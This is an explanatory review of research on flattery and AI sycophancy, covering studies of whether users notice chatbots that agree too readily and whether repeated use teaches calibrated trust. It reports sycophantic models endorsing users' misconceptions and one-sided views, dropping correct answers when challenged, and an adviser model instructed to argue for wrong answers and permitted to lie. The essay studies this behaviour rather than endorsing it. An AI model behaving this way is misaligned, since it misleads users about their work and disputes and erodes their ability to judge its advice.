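Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, marketing researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), tested obviously insincere flattery. They gave students a leaflet from a fictional department store that praised the reader's fashion sense and was plainly meant to win their business. Participants who had only five seconds to answer each question about the leaflet and the store gave much more favourable answers than those who could take as long as they liked (HKUST, 2010).

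Chan and Sengupta treat the hurried answers as measuring implicit attitudes, meaning automatic reactions, and the unhurried ones as measuring explicit attitudes, which people have had time to correct. In their account, the first reaction remains alongside the corrected one. The evidence for this comes largely from delayed choices in another experiment, where participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Among those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who came back three days later to choose.

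With two coupons to choose from, 54% is close to an even split, so the store had almost no advantage just after people saw through the flattery, but a large one after three days. This resembles the sleeper effect, except that the students had no arguments to remember, only a pleasant association with the store.

Reading that the store was expensive and had a limited range lowered participants' considered opinion of it but not their favourable quick reaction. Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* adds that the quick reactions predicted people's stated intentions to shop at the store better than their considered opinions did.

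These were small experiments on students. One had 55 participants, according to HKUST's *The Business of Emotion*. A five-second limit also does not prove that a reaction is unconscious, because it may just leave people less time to think of objections. The coupon result is harder to explain this way, since both groups could take their time choosing.

Chan and Sengupta also found a way to reduce the effect. Participants who first wrote about a good trait of their own had a less favourable quick reaction to the flattering store, while those who wrote about something they wished to change had a more favourable one. This suggests that flattery works partly by meeting a need to feel good about oneself, which advice to watch out for flattery would not remove.

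### The person flattered and the onlooker

People judge flattery of others more harshly than flattery of themselves. Gordon's 1996 meta-analysis found that ingratiation improved the flatterer's standing more with the person flattered than with onlookers. Based on experiments, Vonk (2002) attributed the difference mainly to flattered people's wish to think well of themselves. A friend who reads the café owner's conversation might therefore notice empty praise that the owner had accepted.

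Onlookers have biases too, however. In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta studied how people react when they see someone else receive a compliment that appears sincere. According to HKUST (2016), participants in their four experiments considered a salesperson who praised another customer's dress sense. Their immediate reaction to the salesperson was unfavourable, which the first experiment traced to envy, but their considered opinion could still be positive. Some of the onlooker's extra scepticism is therefore a reaction to someone else being praised, regardless of whether the praise is deserved.

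### Computers that flatter

In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) tested whether flattery works when it comes from a computer. Forty-one people worked on a task with a computer and received sincere praise, flattery or neutral feedback. The people in the flattery group knew that the praise did not depend on how well they did (a sycophancy rate of 1). It therefore told them nothing about their work and should not have changed their view of it.

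People who received flattery from the computer felt better, rated their own performance higher and thought more highly of the computer than the neutral group did. They responded much like the people who received sincere praise. *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop* (Nass and Yen, 2010) reports that participants considered the flattering computer as smart as the accurate one, even though they had been told it could not evaluate them.

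Here people failed to correct even their stated opinion of the computer, whereas the department store's readers corrected theirs when given time. Motive may explain the difference. People have a reason to resent compliments from a store that wants to sell them something, but a computer that praises at random has nothing to gain. Sycophantic chatbots may be closer to the computer, because users rarely see anything the assistant could gain by agreeing.

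In another experiment that Nass and Yen describe, people judged a computer that criticised to be more intelligent than one that praised, although the comments were equally complex. People seem to have roughly followed the correct rule, which is to give an objection more weight than praise. But they used it to judge the computer's intelligence without any evidence that the criticism was right, so a computer could seem just as intelligent by sounding harsh.

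The flattery experiment had only 41 participants, about 14 per group if the groups were equal, so it could not have ruled out a moderate difference between flattery and sincere praise. In the same line of research, *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) reported that people are polite to machines, but when Leichtmann and Nitsch tested a similar idea with robots in 2020, their data did not support it. Their result concerns politeness, so it does not refute the flattery finding, but it is another reason not to rely heavily on a small study that used a 1990s computer.

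### Advisers who declare their interest

Advice can also be biased because the adviser profits from it, and a common remedy is to make the adviser disclose that interest. In 2005, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this remedy in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants guessed the value of jars of coins after a brief look, with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more when the participant's guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. In one version, participants learned that their adviser was paid for high guesses.

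| | Average advice | Average guess | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser paid for accuracy | about $16 | about $14 | $2 |
| Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 | $3 |
| Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 | $6 |

Disclosure led people to discount the advice more, by about $6 instead of $3. But the advisers had raised their figures by $4, so the guesses were still higher than without disclosure. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may have felt entitled to exaggerate more once the other person had been warned, or may have raised their figures to offset the discount they expected.

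The guessers knew the direction of the bias but not its size, much like a user who has only heard that chatbots are sycophantic. The advisers' reaction may not carry over to chatbots, because an on-screen notice does not give a chatbot a new financial reason to exaggerate. The effect of warning labels on users is therefore a separate question.

In 2013, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that when advisers disclosed a conflict of interest, people trusted the advice less but were more likely to follow it. They felt pressure to follow it because refusing would have implied that they thought the adviser was dishonest. The pressure eased when they could choose in private. Chatbot users can normally ignore advice in private, so this effect should be weaker for them.

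Disclosure can help by changing the adviser's behaviour. Sah and Loewenstein reported in 2014 that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest often did so when they would otherwise have had to disclose it. This benefit comes from better advice, so it does not depend on the receiver discounting biased advice correctly.

### When suspicion goes too far

People also discount praise when they have little reason to distrust it. Main, Dahl and Darke reported in 2007 that shoppers trusted a salesperson less after a compliment, even when it came after the purchase and the salesperson no longer had a sale to win. The researchers call this a sinister attribution error, meaning that people see a selfish motive where the situation gives little reason to suspect one.

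Something similar may have happened with the submarine article. When it was attributed to Oppenheimer, a net 36% of opinions moved towards its position, compared with none when it was attributed to *Pravda*. The students had good reason to distrust a Soviet newspaper's choice of facts, but they could still have weighed the arguments. The sample was small, with only 36 readings under *Pravda*'s name. The discount also faded within a month, so a person can discount a source too heavily at first and too lightly a few weeks later.

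People can be more selective about which claims they discount when a speaker's interest is obvious. In 1966, Walster, Aronson and Abrahams had people read a criminal's views on the power of the courts. He had little influence when he argued for weaker courts, which would have suited him, but was highly persuasive when he argued for stronger ones. A chatbot's objection should gain credibility in the same way, but only with a user who has noticed that the chatbot usually agrees.

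## Do users notice when an AI agrees too readily?

Users often notice when an AI praises them too much, but they are much worse at noticing when it takes their side. In most experiments, people trust an agreeable AI at least as much as a more critical one, and some describe the agreeable one as objective. People who mistake its agreement for independent judgement have no reason to discount it.

### Advice about quarrels

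Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In each dispute, forum voters had decided against the person who posted, but GPT-4o had sided with that person. Participants read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of the person's behaviour. In the third experiment, people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a sycophantic or a critical AI for eight turns.

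Afterwards they rated the quarrel and the AI on seven-point scales. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy in points:

| | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, stated source varied (801 people) | Own quarrel (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
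| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

An exploratory analysis of participants' letters to the other person came closer to measuring behaviour. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

The rise in trust suggests that people did not suspect sycophancy. Suppose someone is 80% sure they were in the right. An accurate adviser, who judges quarrels correctly 90% of the time, would agree with them 74% of the time, and an adviser who guesses would agree half the time. If the adviser is equally likely to be either kind, agreement raises the chance that the adviser is accurate from 50% to 60%, so some extra trust is reasonable. But if there is a third, equally likely kind that always agrees, agreement leaves the chance of an accurate adviser at 33%,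 where it started, and raises the chance of a sycophant from 33% to 45%. A user who took sycophancy seriously would have had little reason to trust the AI more.

In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants reported trusting the supposed AI less, by 1.09 points on integrity, but its replies changed their view of the quarrel about as much as replies attributed to a person. Sycophancy had a stronger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective, and many described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

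Readers often took neutral replies as mild approval, so the experiments didn't include any. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. In the real quarrels, nobody established who was right, so the results don't show how much of the added conviction was mistaken.

### Bad advice on a practical task

People might notice sycophancy more easily when it spoils their work. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested this with 24 undergraduates who knew basic machine learning. Each student tried to fix two faulty prediction programs, using a different chatbot for each. When a student voiced a misconception, one chatbot endorsed it and the other corrected it. The researchers did not tell students that the chatbots differed.

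With the corrective chatbot, students achieved an average of 49% of the possible improvement. With the sycophantic one, they achieved 5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. They relied on both about equally, although the sycophantic chatbot's advice was much worse. They over-relied on the sycophantic chatbot for 47% of their working time and on the corrective one for 3%.

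Students' ratings of the two chatbots' helpfulness and reliability did not differ significantly. In interviews, 12 students saw no difference between the chatbots, five mentioned other differences, such as formatting, and seven described something like sycophancy. Students did notice some of the consequences of sycophancy. They rated the corrective chatbot higher for suggesting alternatives and thought their program had improved more with it. But many attributed the difference to their own questions. One student believed the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked it open-ended questions.

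Twelve of these 24 students described chatbots in everyday use that gave inconsistent answers in order to agree with them. Only four of those 12 had recognised sycophancy in the experiment, compared with three of the other 12. Already knowing about sycophancy apparently did little to help students recognise it.

With only 24 students, the study could have missed a moderate difference in ratings. The gap in performance may also be larger than in ordinary use, because the corrective chatbot had more information about the students' errors than a normal assistant would. A separate model with access to the solutions identified each student's misconceptions for both chatbots.

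People can also notice that an AI is moving towards their opinion without realising how far. Participants in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) perceived a much smaller shift in the chatbot's opinion than the researchers measured. They rated a standard chatbot and a personalised one as about equally sycophantic, at 4.6 and 4.4 on a nine-point scale.

### Why praise gives agreement away

The chatbots in the machine-learning experiment differed mainly in whether they agreed, and much less in tone. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied agreement and tone separately. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Each version began with a balanced overview and asked for the person's opinion. It then either argued for that opinion or kept presenting both sides, in either a complimentary or a neutral tone. Participants rated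 its authenticity, meaning how far it seemed sincere and not just eager to please, on a seven-point scale:

| | Complimentary tone | Neutral tone |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot adopts the user's opinion | 3.55 | 4.09 |
| Chatbot presents both sides | 4.03 | 3.71 |

Sun and Wang found that agreeing with users made a complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and a neutral one seem more authentic. In their analysis, trust rose and fell with perceived authenticity. People became suspicious when compliments were combined with agreement, but not of compliments alone, since the complimentary chatbot that presented both sides scored almost as high as the neutral one that agreed.

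Participants' comments fit this explanation. Among those whose chatbot complimented them and agreed with them, 26 expressed scepticism, and one compared it to a "yes man". A participant whose chatbot agreed in a neutral tone also noticed the agreement, but thought it agreed because "I was making good points".

Users can spot flattery more easily than slanted agreement because the evidence of flattery is in the reply. If an assistant calls a café owner's ordinary plan brilliant, the owner can see that the word doesn't fit. If it calmly gives three reasons why the street suits a café, the owner would have to know what it tells people who dislike the street to tell whether its agreement is slanted. Within one conversation, an honest AI that finds the plan convincing and a sycophantic AI that would support any plan can give the same reply. The owner already believes in the plan, so the obvious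 explanation for the agreement is that the plan is good.

Calm agreement may strengthen opinions, as one-sided facts did in the experiment by Rathje and colleagues. Sun and Wang found that, among people who started with a favourable or unfavourable opinion of self-driving cars, 73% of those who used the neutral, agreeing chatbot kept or strengthened it, compared with 57% of those who used the neutral, balanced one. They did not report a significance test for this difference, and attitudes barely changed on average.

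The effect on authenticity was small, explaining about 2% of the variation in ratings. Participants also saw little difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for how complimentary they were and the neutral ones 4.81. Cheng and colleagues' first experiment provides some independent support. Sycophancy added 0.57 points less to trust in the AI's integrity when the reply was warm and human-like than when it was neutral, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The warm tone had no detectable effect on how far the reply changed people's view of the quarrel, so a tone that makes people warier of an AI may not make them resist what it tells them.

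### When the agreement is obvious

An early experiment found much more distrust. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Participants gave a first answer, then checked it with either ordinary ChatGPT or a custom version that agreed with whatever they said. They had to consult the model on the first question, but doing so was optional for the other two. Of the 50 people with ordinary ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 of the 50 with the sycophantic version.

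Carro told half of each group the correct answer after each question. In the sycophantic group, reported trust fell significantly only among people who were told the answers. But many of the others also noticed the problem. Sixteen of them followed the sycophantic model throughout, and 15 of the 16 said it was unreliable or inaccurate. Twelve said this was because it tended to agree with them.

These people probably noticed because they knew they were guessing. Someone who picks a month at random has a one in twelve chance of being right, so it is suspicious when the model confirms one guess after another. People describing a quarrel usually already think they are right, so agreement doesn't surprise them. Carro also acknowledges that the model's agreement was highly exaggerated.

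The behavioural result is hard to interpret because the sycophantic model repeated the participant's own answer, so "following" it meant submitting one's first guess. A participant could do this while ignoring the model completely, which may be why 16 people followed a model that nearly all of them called unreliable. Carro also excluded 70 participants, some because the sycophantic model had malfunctioned and favoured accuracy over agreement. The remaining sample therefore contains only people whose model agreed as instructed, whereas real assistants agree less consistently.

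### Users notice disagreement

People react more strongly when an AI disagrees with them than when it agrees too much. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Each person talked to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline version had no special instructions, and the objective version was told to judge claims on their merits while remaining respectful. The soft sycophantic version was told to validate the user gently, and the hard sycophantic version was told to validate the user at the expense of accuracy.

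Naveed and Fain also asked each version factual questions and repeatedly challenged its answers. The table shows each version's final accuracy and the results from the policy discussions. Ratings are differences from the objective version, in points on a five-point scale.

| Version | Correct after repeated challenges | Respect | Satisfaction | Discussions after which the user was less confident |
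|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – | 13.9% |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 | 3.6% |
| Soft sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 | 7.0% |
| Hard sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 | 9.7% |

Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and trusted it less than the baseline. Their ratings of the baseline and the two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly, although the hard version abandoned almost every correct answer under pressure in a test that participants never saw. The baseline was already sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated opinions on 72% to 80% of test questions, so the three may have seemed similar in a short discussion.

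People changed their opinion in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions, even though they rated the objective version lower. The objective version was more likely than the baseline to leave them less confident, which suggests that they took some of its objections seriously. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the AI expressed it.

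In a second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from the same four versions. The quality of their final drafts did not differ detectably between versions, so users had little chance to discover from their results that their assistant was sycophantic.

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments in which participants considered disagreeable chatbots highly biased and sycophantic ones unbiased. They may have been right that a chatbot designed to disagree was biased, but they didn't apply the same standard to one designed to agree. This could lead users to discount an AI's objections more than its agreement, when they should do the opposite with a sycophantic AI. One student in Bo and colleagues' study did this when the corrective chatbot correctly identified a particular fault in the program. The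 student ignored the advice and rated the chatbot as unreliable for giving it.

### What users say about sycophancy

In experiments, researchers usually ask participants about sycophancy at the end of a short session. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, instead studied what people write about it unprompted, using 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's ChatGPT forum, all from the second half of 2025. The collection shows how these users noticed sycophancy and what they did next, but not how many users notice it, since people who post about it usually have.

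Some users recognise sycophancy and welcome it. By a rough count based on word lists, about 10% of the discussion expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and about 9% serious concern. Those who valued it included people dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation, and some said ChatGPT's validation helped them through a crisis. They may want comfort more than an assessment, and if so, it matters less to them that agreement is weak evidence. They could still come to believe the praise, as people did in Fogg and Nass's experiment with a flattering computer.

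Other users try to filter out the flattery. One described skipping the compliments to get to the real content. This saves time, but it removes the most visible warning sign and leaves any one-sided arguments in place. ChatGPT had convinced another user that a project would succeed. After learning about its sycophancy, this user gave up the project and wrote, "I can't tell what's real anymore." That is close to blanket discounting, since the project was not necessarily bad just because ChatGPT's praise was worthless.

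Users can also be slow to notice that an AI has agreed too readily. Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, quote a user who asked ChatGPT about a conflict with a colleague. ChatGPT endorsed every suspicion and praised the user's bravery in raising the matter. The user later concluded that they had read too much into the colleague's behaviour, and that acting on the advice would have escalated an imaginary conflict.

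Users most easily notice stock praise, such as calling a routine question "fantastic". Noshin and colleagues found that users also caught ChatGPT agreeing too readily when they knew the subject, compared its answer with another source, or noticed that it reversed its position when they reworded a question. Some proposed bad business ideas to see whether it would object. Apart from spotting praise, these methods all require information from outside the reply, and users without it are likely to miss calm, one-sided agreement. A student in Bo and colleagues' experiment said that wrong answers are easy to spot in a field you know well, but that they could not really tell during the experiment.

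## Does repeated use teach people how far to trust an AI?

Repeated use can teach people how far to trust an AI if they soon find out whether its advice was right. Without that feedback, they tend to judge the AI partly by how often it agrees with them, which favours sycophantic AIs.

### Five conversations with a good or bad adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on how an AI's track record affects its influence. They wrote 30 two-choice questions, half about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts. One was about what happens to the water level in a swimming pool when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. The level goes down, but only 19% of students in a preliminary test got this right. Across all the questions, students averaged 47% correct, slightly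 worse than guessing.

Participants answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. They told participants only that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically.

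The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. In the first experiment, they covered four questions that the participant had answered confidently, two correctly and two wrongly. The adviser argued for the right answer in all four, two or none of these conversations, depending on the group. In the fifth conversation it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

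The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they felt unsure about, 95% of those whose adviser had always been right switched to its answer, compared with 80% when it had been right half the time and 61% when it had always been wrong. The difference between the always-right and always-wrong groups was statistically significant, but the middle group did not differ significantly from either.

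People therefore learned from feedback, but 61% is high for an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row. By Bayes' rule, someone who began with no idea how accurate the adviser was should put its chance of being right next time at one in six. Many participants probably began with more trust than that. Someone who started as if they had already seen the adviser get nine of ten questions right would still put its chance at 64%. These participants were roughly 60% sure of their own answers, so a 64% chance would just about justify giving them up.

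Feedback didn't teach participants which of the adviser's claims to believe. In the fifth conversation, the adviser was right about half the time, regardless of its earlier record. Participants accepted its answer in 76% of cases where it was right and 82% of cases where it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In signal detection terms, feedback had changed their response bias towards this adviser, but their sensitivity was still about zero.

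### The same conversations without feedback

In the second experiment, another 128 students had the same conversations but did not learn the correct answers. The adviser's record made almost no difference. The adviser persuaded 90% of participants if it had always been right and 89% if it had always been wrong.

Because the first two experiments took place at different times, the third randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also made the last question a harder test for the adviser. Participants had answered this question correctly and were 95% confident on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Some participants had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint stating which answer was correct. The table shows how many participants adopted the adviser's answer to the last question in each experiment, including a fourth that compared AI and human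 advisers:

| Experiment | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: unsure, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: unsure, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: sure, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: sure, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: hint only, feedback | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: hint only, no feedback | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI adviser, feedback | 90% | 55% | – |
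| 4: human adviser, feedback | 51% | 45% | – |

The third experiment confirmed that the adviser's track record mattered only when people got feedback. Among people without feedback, the always-wrong adviser had a 10-point advantage, but this was within the margin of error. Hints persuaded fewer people than conversations did but showed a similar pattern, so people can learn how reliable a source is without building rapport with it.

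A good record can also lead people to trust an adviser too much. Two-thirds of the participants who had seen the adviser proved right four times followed its advice and gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of.

Participants without feedback did notice some of the bad advice. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first four conversations of the second experiment, participants switched to its side 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. At the end, they also rated the always-wrong adviser as making incorrect statements more often (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Yet they followed both advisers equally on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

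When people had feedback, their stated trust in an adviser also differed from its influence on them. In the first experiment, participants rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but most of them still took its advice.

Across all four experiments, AI advisers were more persuasive when arguing for right answers than for wrong ones only if the participant felt confident. The advantage was about 17 percentage points at 90% confidence and about one point at 50%. However, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who described themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade, while those who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

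### Trust that starts high

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants. All 263 people receiving advice got feedback. The researchers did not tell them whether their adviser was a person or an AI, but 94% of those with an AI guessed correctly. In the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, the AI persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with, while human advisers persuaded 50%.

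A good record helped the AI but made no reliable difference for human advisers. One possible reason is that people assigned to defend a correct answer often defended it badly. For example, one claimed that helium lets a balloon "defy gravity". Feedback could show that such an adviser was right, but the explanation gave little reason to trust the adviser's next answer.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and "is lost rather than gained", but their results partly qualify this. In the third experiment, the always-right adviser persuaded 38% of people without feedback and 67% of those with it, which suggests that confirmed successes can build trust. In the fourth, an exploratory comparison found a rise from 74% to 90% relative to first conversations in which the AI was equally likely to be right or wrong.

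Earlier research on advice also suggests that an adviser's good reputation is easier to lose than to gain. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) measured how much weight people gave to advice and, in a fourth study, how much they would pay for it. It found that an adviser's reputation formed quickly and changed asymmetrically.

This asymmetry protects users from a sycophantic AI only if they see its mistakes. Seeing a few could undo trust built over weeks, and users might then trust the AI too little, since some people who see an algorithm err abandon it even when it outperforms the alternative. If users never see the mistakes, their initial trust can remain high however poor the advice is.

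### Errors, motives and flattery

Participants in the first experiment also rated possible reasons for the adviser's incorrect statements. For the always-wrong adviser, accidental error averaged 5.7 out of 7 and deliberate instruction to mislead averaged 5.9. Participants knew that much of the advice was bad but could not tell whether it was accidental or deliberate.

Ignorance and sycophancy can both lead an AI to give bad advice, but they call for different corrections. An AI that lacks knowledge may be wrong whether it praises or objects, so the user should discount both, whereas sycophancy is a reason to discount only the praise. A café owner who attributes several bad approvals to general incompetence will also discount the AI's warning about the rent. Feedback on whether advice was right can therefore lead users to discount everything the AI says if they misunderstand why it was wrong.

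Jones and colleagues also searched the conversations for tactics associated with successful persuasion, and found the strongest association with flattery. After they adjusted for the other tactics, the odds that the AI would win over someone who disagreed were 1.8 times as high if it flattered them. The odds were 2.5 times as high when the researchers looked only at the AI's opening message, which suggests that the AI was not just flattering people who were already coming round. However, the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the success. GPT-5 also persuaded people well while flattering them far less often than GPT-4.5, so flattery was not essential.

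This flattery came from an AI that disagreed with the user, so it may have aroused less suspicion than the mix of compliments and agreement in Sun and Wang's experiment.

In these experiments, the model argued for assigned answers and always opposed the participant in the last conversation. The results therefore show how a track record changes the influence of an AI's disagreement. They do not test ordinary sycophancy, in which the AI would have agreed with the participant. Participants also had no financial reason to be accurate, and five short conversations in one session may not resemble months of use. Comparisons of frequent and infrequent AI users are more relevant to long-term use.

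### When agreement stands in for accuracy

The design also meant that participants could not tell how accurate an adviser was from how often it agreed with them, a cue that people normally use. In the first four conversations, every adviser agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice. The always-right adviser agreed with the participant's two correct answers, and the always-wrong one agreed with the two incorrect answers.

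Outside the laboratory, this count is often the only record a user has. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, explain why it can be useful. Suppose a user is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions, and an adviser who judges independently is right on 90%. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement rate = (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.1) = 0.58

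An accurate adviser agrees with the user more often than one who guesses, who would agree 50% of the time. But a sycophant who always repeats the user's answer agrees 100% of the time and is right only 60% of the time. A user who judges advisers by agreement would therefore rate the sycophant far above the accurate adviser, even though following the sycophant gives the user no more right answers than having no adviser.

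Overconfidence makes this worse. The last column of the table shows how accurate each adviser would seem to a user who wrongly believes that they themselves are right 95% of the time, and who assumes that every adviser judges independently:

| Adviser | Actually right | Agrees with the user | Seems to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Accurate | 90% | 58% | 59% |
| Perfect | 100% | 60% | 61% |
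| Always agrees | 60% | 100% | 100% |

This user would see little difference between a perfect adviser and one who guesses. A user who knew their own accuracy was 60% could avoid the mistake, because even a perfect independent adviser would agree with them only 60% of the time. Agreement well above 60% would show that the adviser was copying them or sharing their errors.

Agreement is a better measure of an independent adviser's accuracy when users give more weight to questions they feel sure about. Suppose a user feels sure about 40 of 100 questions and gets 30 of those right, but gets only half of the other 60 right. The accurate adviser would then agree with the user on 70% of the sure questions, and the guesser still on 50%. The sycophant would agree on all of them, so the extra weight would not help the user identify it as a sycophant.

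Feedback would usually expose the sycophant quickly. It has an 8% chance of answering five questions without an error, compared with 59% for the accurate adviser. However, every mistake the sycophant makes is one the user made first, so users may blame themselves, as some students in Bo and colleagues' experiment did.

### Experiments on agreement

Pescetelli and Yeung tested how people use agreement by asking them which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots. They adjusted the difficulty so that participants answered correctly about 70% of the time. After each answer, one of several virtual advisers agreed or disagreed, and the participant could revise the answer and their confidence in it.

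When the advisers judged independently, participants gave more weight to those who were right 80% of the time than to those who were right 60%, even without feedback. This differs from Jones and colleagues' result, but here agreement was a valid clue to accuracy, and participants had hundreds of trials to learn from.

A second experiment with 46 people separated agreement from accuracy. Some advisers were right 80% of the time but agreed with the participant only 60% of the time, and for others these rates were reversed. Without feedback, participants rated the advisers who agreed more often as more competent, and accuracy had no detectable effect on their ratings. Their revised answers followed a similar pattern, except that accuracy had a small effect. With feedback, accuracy mattered more, but participants still preferred advisers who agreed more often over equally accurate ones who agreed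 less.

Advisers who usually agreed were also more influential when they disagreed. If the same holds for a sycophantic AI, its frequent agreement could make users take its rare objections more seriously, which would be useful. But because they trusted it more, users would also give more weight to its undeserved praise.

In a third experiment, the advisers had equal overall accuracy and agreed with participants equally often, but differed in when they agreed. Without feedback, participants gave the highest ratings to an adviser who agreed more often when they felt sure, although the difference was statistically reliable against only one of the two other advisers. With feedback, they preferred an adviser who agreed more often when they felt unsure, and who therefore told them more that they did not already know. The groups in these experiments had only about 25 people each, so the smaller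 differences are uncertain.

*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found the same tendency with machine advice. In the study, 301 people predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. After each prediction, they saw a machine-learning model's prediction and could change their own. The first 20 cases were ones that people in an earlier test had felt sure about. The model was right on 70% of these in every group, but it matched the most popular answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of them, depending on the group.

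Participants never learned whether the model's predictions were correct. On ten further cases that people found uncertain, the model made the same predictions for every group, but participants who had seen the most agreement switched to its answer more often than those who had seen the least. Reliance rose with agreement whether the model was right or wrong. Participants who had seen the most agreement also considered the model more accurate, competent and reliable, although its accuracy had been the same across groups.

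This changed when people were told how accurate the model had been. In a second experiment, 466 people learned after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. People relied more on the model when they saw the higher score, and its earlier agreement with them no longer had a detectable overall effect on their choices. Among those who saw the 80% score, however, the model that had agreed more was still rated as more competent and reliable.

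In a third experiment, with 402 people, a model's disagreement on cases people felt sure about reduced their reliance on it when it had mostly agreed with them on other such cases. When it had mostly agreed on cases they felt unsure about, the disagreement made no detectable difference. Lu and Yin warn that people who feel they lack expertise may therefore not be alarmed enough when a model contradicts something they are sure of.

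These experiments suggest how the extra trust that Cheng and colleagues observed after one sycophantic exchange could grow with repeated use, though none of them used a chatbot that changed its opinion mid-conversation to suit the user.

### Where everyday use provides feedback

When an assistant wrongly approves code, the user often finds out quickly, because the program may fail within seconds. But this feedback covers only what the user runs. A program can pass a test and still have a security flaw or a design that causes trouble months later.

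In many other uses, feedback comes late or is hard to interpret. Jones and colleagues cite financial, dietary and career advice, where results take time, and business decisions, where results depend on many other things. If the café closes after a year, the owner may not know whether the plan was bad or a new competitor took the customers. By then the developer may also have replaced the model that praised the plan.

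Some advice prevents the user from ever finding out whether it was right. Lu and Yin mention college admissions, where nobody can observe how a rejected applicant would have done. Similarly, if the café owner turns down a lease because the assistant objected to the rent, the objection may have been excellent advice, but the owner won't find out whether the café would have failed. If the assistant praises the plan and the owner signs, the owner will eventually see how the café does. Users may therefore have fewer chances to learn that an AI's objections are reliable than to learn that its agreement is unreliable.

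Users may never get clear feedback about who was right in a personal conflict, and the other person's reaction can seem to confirm bad advice. If an assistant tells someone that they owe a friend no apology and the friend then stops calling, they may take the silence as proof that the friend was unreasonable. Anthropic found more sycophancy in conversations about relationships than in guidance conversations overall, so users may meet more of it where they have less chance of learning to recognise it.

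People also use the same assistant for different kinds of tasks, and may carry trust from one to another. Lu and Yin's participants formed an impression of the model from cases they felt sure about, then applied that impression to cases they found uncertain. A programmer whose assistant has written working code all week has good evidence about its code, but very little about whether it would tell them they were wrong in a quarrel.

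## Do people overreact after seeing an AI make mistakes?

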